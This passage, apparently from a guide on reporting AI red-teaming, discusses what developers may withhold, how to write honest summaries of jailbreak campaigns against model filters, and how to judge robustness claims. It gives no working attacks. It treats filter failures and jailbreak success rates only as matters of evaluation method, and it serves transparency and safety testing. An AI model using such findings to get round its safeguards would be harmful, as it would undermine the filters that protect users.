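Developers have some good reasons to withhold detail. A working prompt, or a precise account of how a filter failed, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of *attention hazards*, where a report alerts malicious people to a possibility they had overlooked. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, because later models may train on them.

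These reasons apply to very little of the stage log. Readers can't learn how to attack anything from the number of campaigns, the hours, the dates, the stopping rule or the number of successes. The time to the first success is more sensitive, since a low figure might encourage people to try, but developers have published such figures, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. A worried developer can wait to publish the figure until it has repaired the weakness.

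Repairs need only a general description, such as "retrained the input filter". The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly recommends that developers share as much detail about safeguards as they can without making the safeguards ineffective.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold details. A rival could learn something from the dates and budget of a test, but a developer can publish after release, when the dates matter less. It can also label versions with arbitrary codes, as long as readers can tell which code refers to the released version. Reed and colleagues found that for each of eight STREAM criteria, at least one developer had already published everything needed to meet it, so competitors that claim secrecy would need to explain why they couldn't do the same.

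For details that really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The statement should specify what the body checked, because "we reviewed the testing" could mean almost anything. A statement such as "We compared the log with the developer's records and found no missing stages" is valuable evidence.

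*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure for outside reviews: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary and a detailed report. A bare statement carries little risk but gives the public no findings to assess. A stage log would fit in a summary. How much to publish is still in dispute, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report about an industry fight over it. Whatever the developer decides, it should list what it has withheld and why, so that readers can tell deliberate omissions from accidental ones.

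### A flawed summary and a corrected one

Many people will read only the summary. Each column below is a complete summary of the test in the log, and each row shows how to correct one sentence.

| Flawed | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Experts carried out 60 red-team campaigns, totalling 1,000 hours. | Twenty specialists each ran one campaign against each of three versions. Version 3, which the developer will release, faced 20 campaigns totalling 240 hours. |
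| Only 6.7% of campaigns succeeded. | Three campaigns succeeded against version 1, one against version 2 and none against version 3. |
| All identified issues were fixed. | The developer changed the filters after each of the first two stages. It then ran the four successful attacks 14 times each against version 3, and none worked. |
| The final version withstood every attack, so it is robust against experts. | The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 13.9%, for campaigns like those in the third stage. |
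| Each round of repairs made the system safer. | The fall in successes may be due to the repairs, the shorter campaigns or chance. |
| Testing covered realistic misuse. | Attackers used only English, no campaign lasted more than 30 hours, and no attacker knew how the filters worked. |

The first two flawed sentences are accurate but misleading. Red-teamers spent three-quarters of the 1,000 hours attacking versions that nobody will use, and the 6.7% success rate doesn't match the rate for any of the three versions (15%, 5% and 0%). The third may also be true, but readers can't tell how the developer checked. The fourth draws a conclusion about experts in general from 20 campaigns.

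The sentence about repairs is the most tempting to write, because it describes what the developer hoped to achieve and the numbers appear to support it. To justify it, the developer would have needed the comparison with version 1 described earlier.

The corrected summary is longer and less impressive, but it still contains good news. The four known attacks no longer work, and the third stage met the plan's target.

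### Common phrases and the evidence they need

Some phrases appear in many reports and can describe very different amounts of evidence. The last column gives example wording for a developer that has less evidence than the phrase needs.

| Phrase | Evidence it needs | Wording for weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "No universal jailbreak was found" | A definition of "universal"; the number and length of independent campaigns against the released version; how often the same team finds a known jailbreak | "Twelve people spent 150 hours looking for one prompt that worked on all ten requests, and did not find one. The developer has not measured how often they would find a known jailbreak." |
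| "All identified issues were fixed" | Repeated reruns of every successful attack, and variations of it, against the released version | "The developer changed the filter after each success. Each original prompt failed when rerun once." |
| "More robust than its predecessor" | Attacks on both versions by equally skilled people with the same time, and enough campaigns to detect a difference | "The new version refused more prompts from a fixed set. Most of those prompts had been chosen because they worked on the old version." |
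| "Attack success rate below 1%" | The unit, and enough independent trials of that unit to support the bound | "None of 520 single prompts succeeded. Nobody tested longer campaigns." |
| "Tested by independent experts" | The experts' own statement of what they tested, and freedom to publish their findings | "Outside experts tested an earlier version. The developer wrote this account of their results." |
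| "Extensively red-teamed" | The stage log | "The released version faced 20 campaigns, averaging 12 hours." |

A team whose definition of "universal" requires an attack to work on all ten requests should still report one that worked on nine.

The word "identified" can also mislead, because a team that searched for an afternoon and found nothing can truthfully say it fixed every issue it identified.

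### Questions for any report

A reader can check most reports with these questions:

1. Which version will people use, and how many campaigns did that version face?
2. What counts as one trial, and did the attackers share what they learned?
3. Do the stages add up to the totals, and are any stage numbers missing?
4. What was the stopping rule, when did the developer write it down, and why did testing actually stop?
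5. Did the attackers' skills, access or hours change between stages?
6. How often does this team find a weakness that is known to be there?
7. Who decided what counted as a success, and how often were they wrong?
8. What did the developer withhold, and has anyone independent seen it?
9. Do the findings reflect a bad system or a good search?

Comparing success rates across developers can mislead, because one red team may be more skilled than the other. Suppose one developer reports successes in six of 20 campaigns and another in two of 20, so the second system looks safer. Suppose also that both teams attacked the same positive control, and the first team broke it in 16 of 20 campaigns and the second in only four. The first team then succeeded against its developer's system three-eighths as often as against the control, and the second team half as often. These numbers are too small to rank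 the systems, but with the control results included, they no longer give a reason to prefer the second.

When two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their findings also helps estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are the same, the second team found 40% of the first team's weaknesses. If it also found about 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total, and about six remain undiscovered. If all eight had been among the first team's ten, there would probably be few left. The true total is usually higher than the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones.

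If a regulator counts every finding against the developer, all developers have a reason to hire weaker attackers. The regulator would do better to ask what each team could have found, and to be more suspicious of a short list of findings from a team that has never shown it can break a system.
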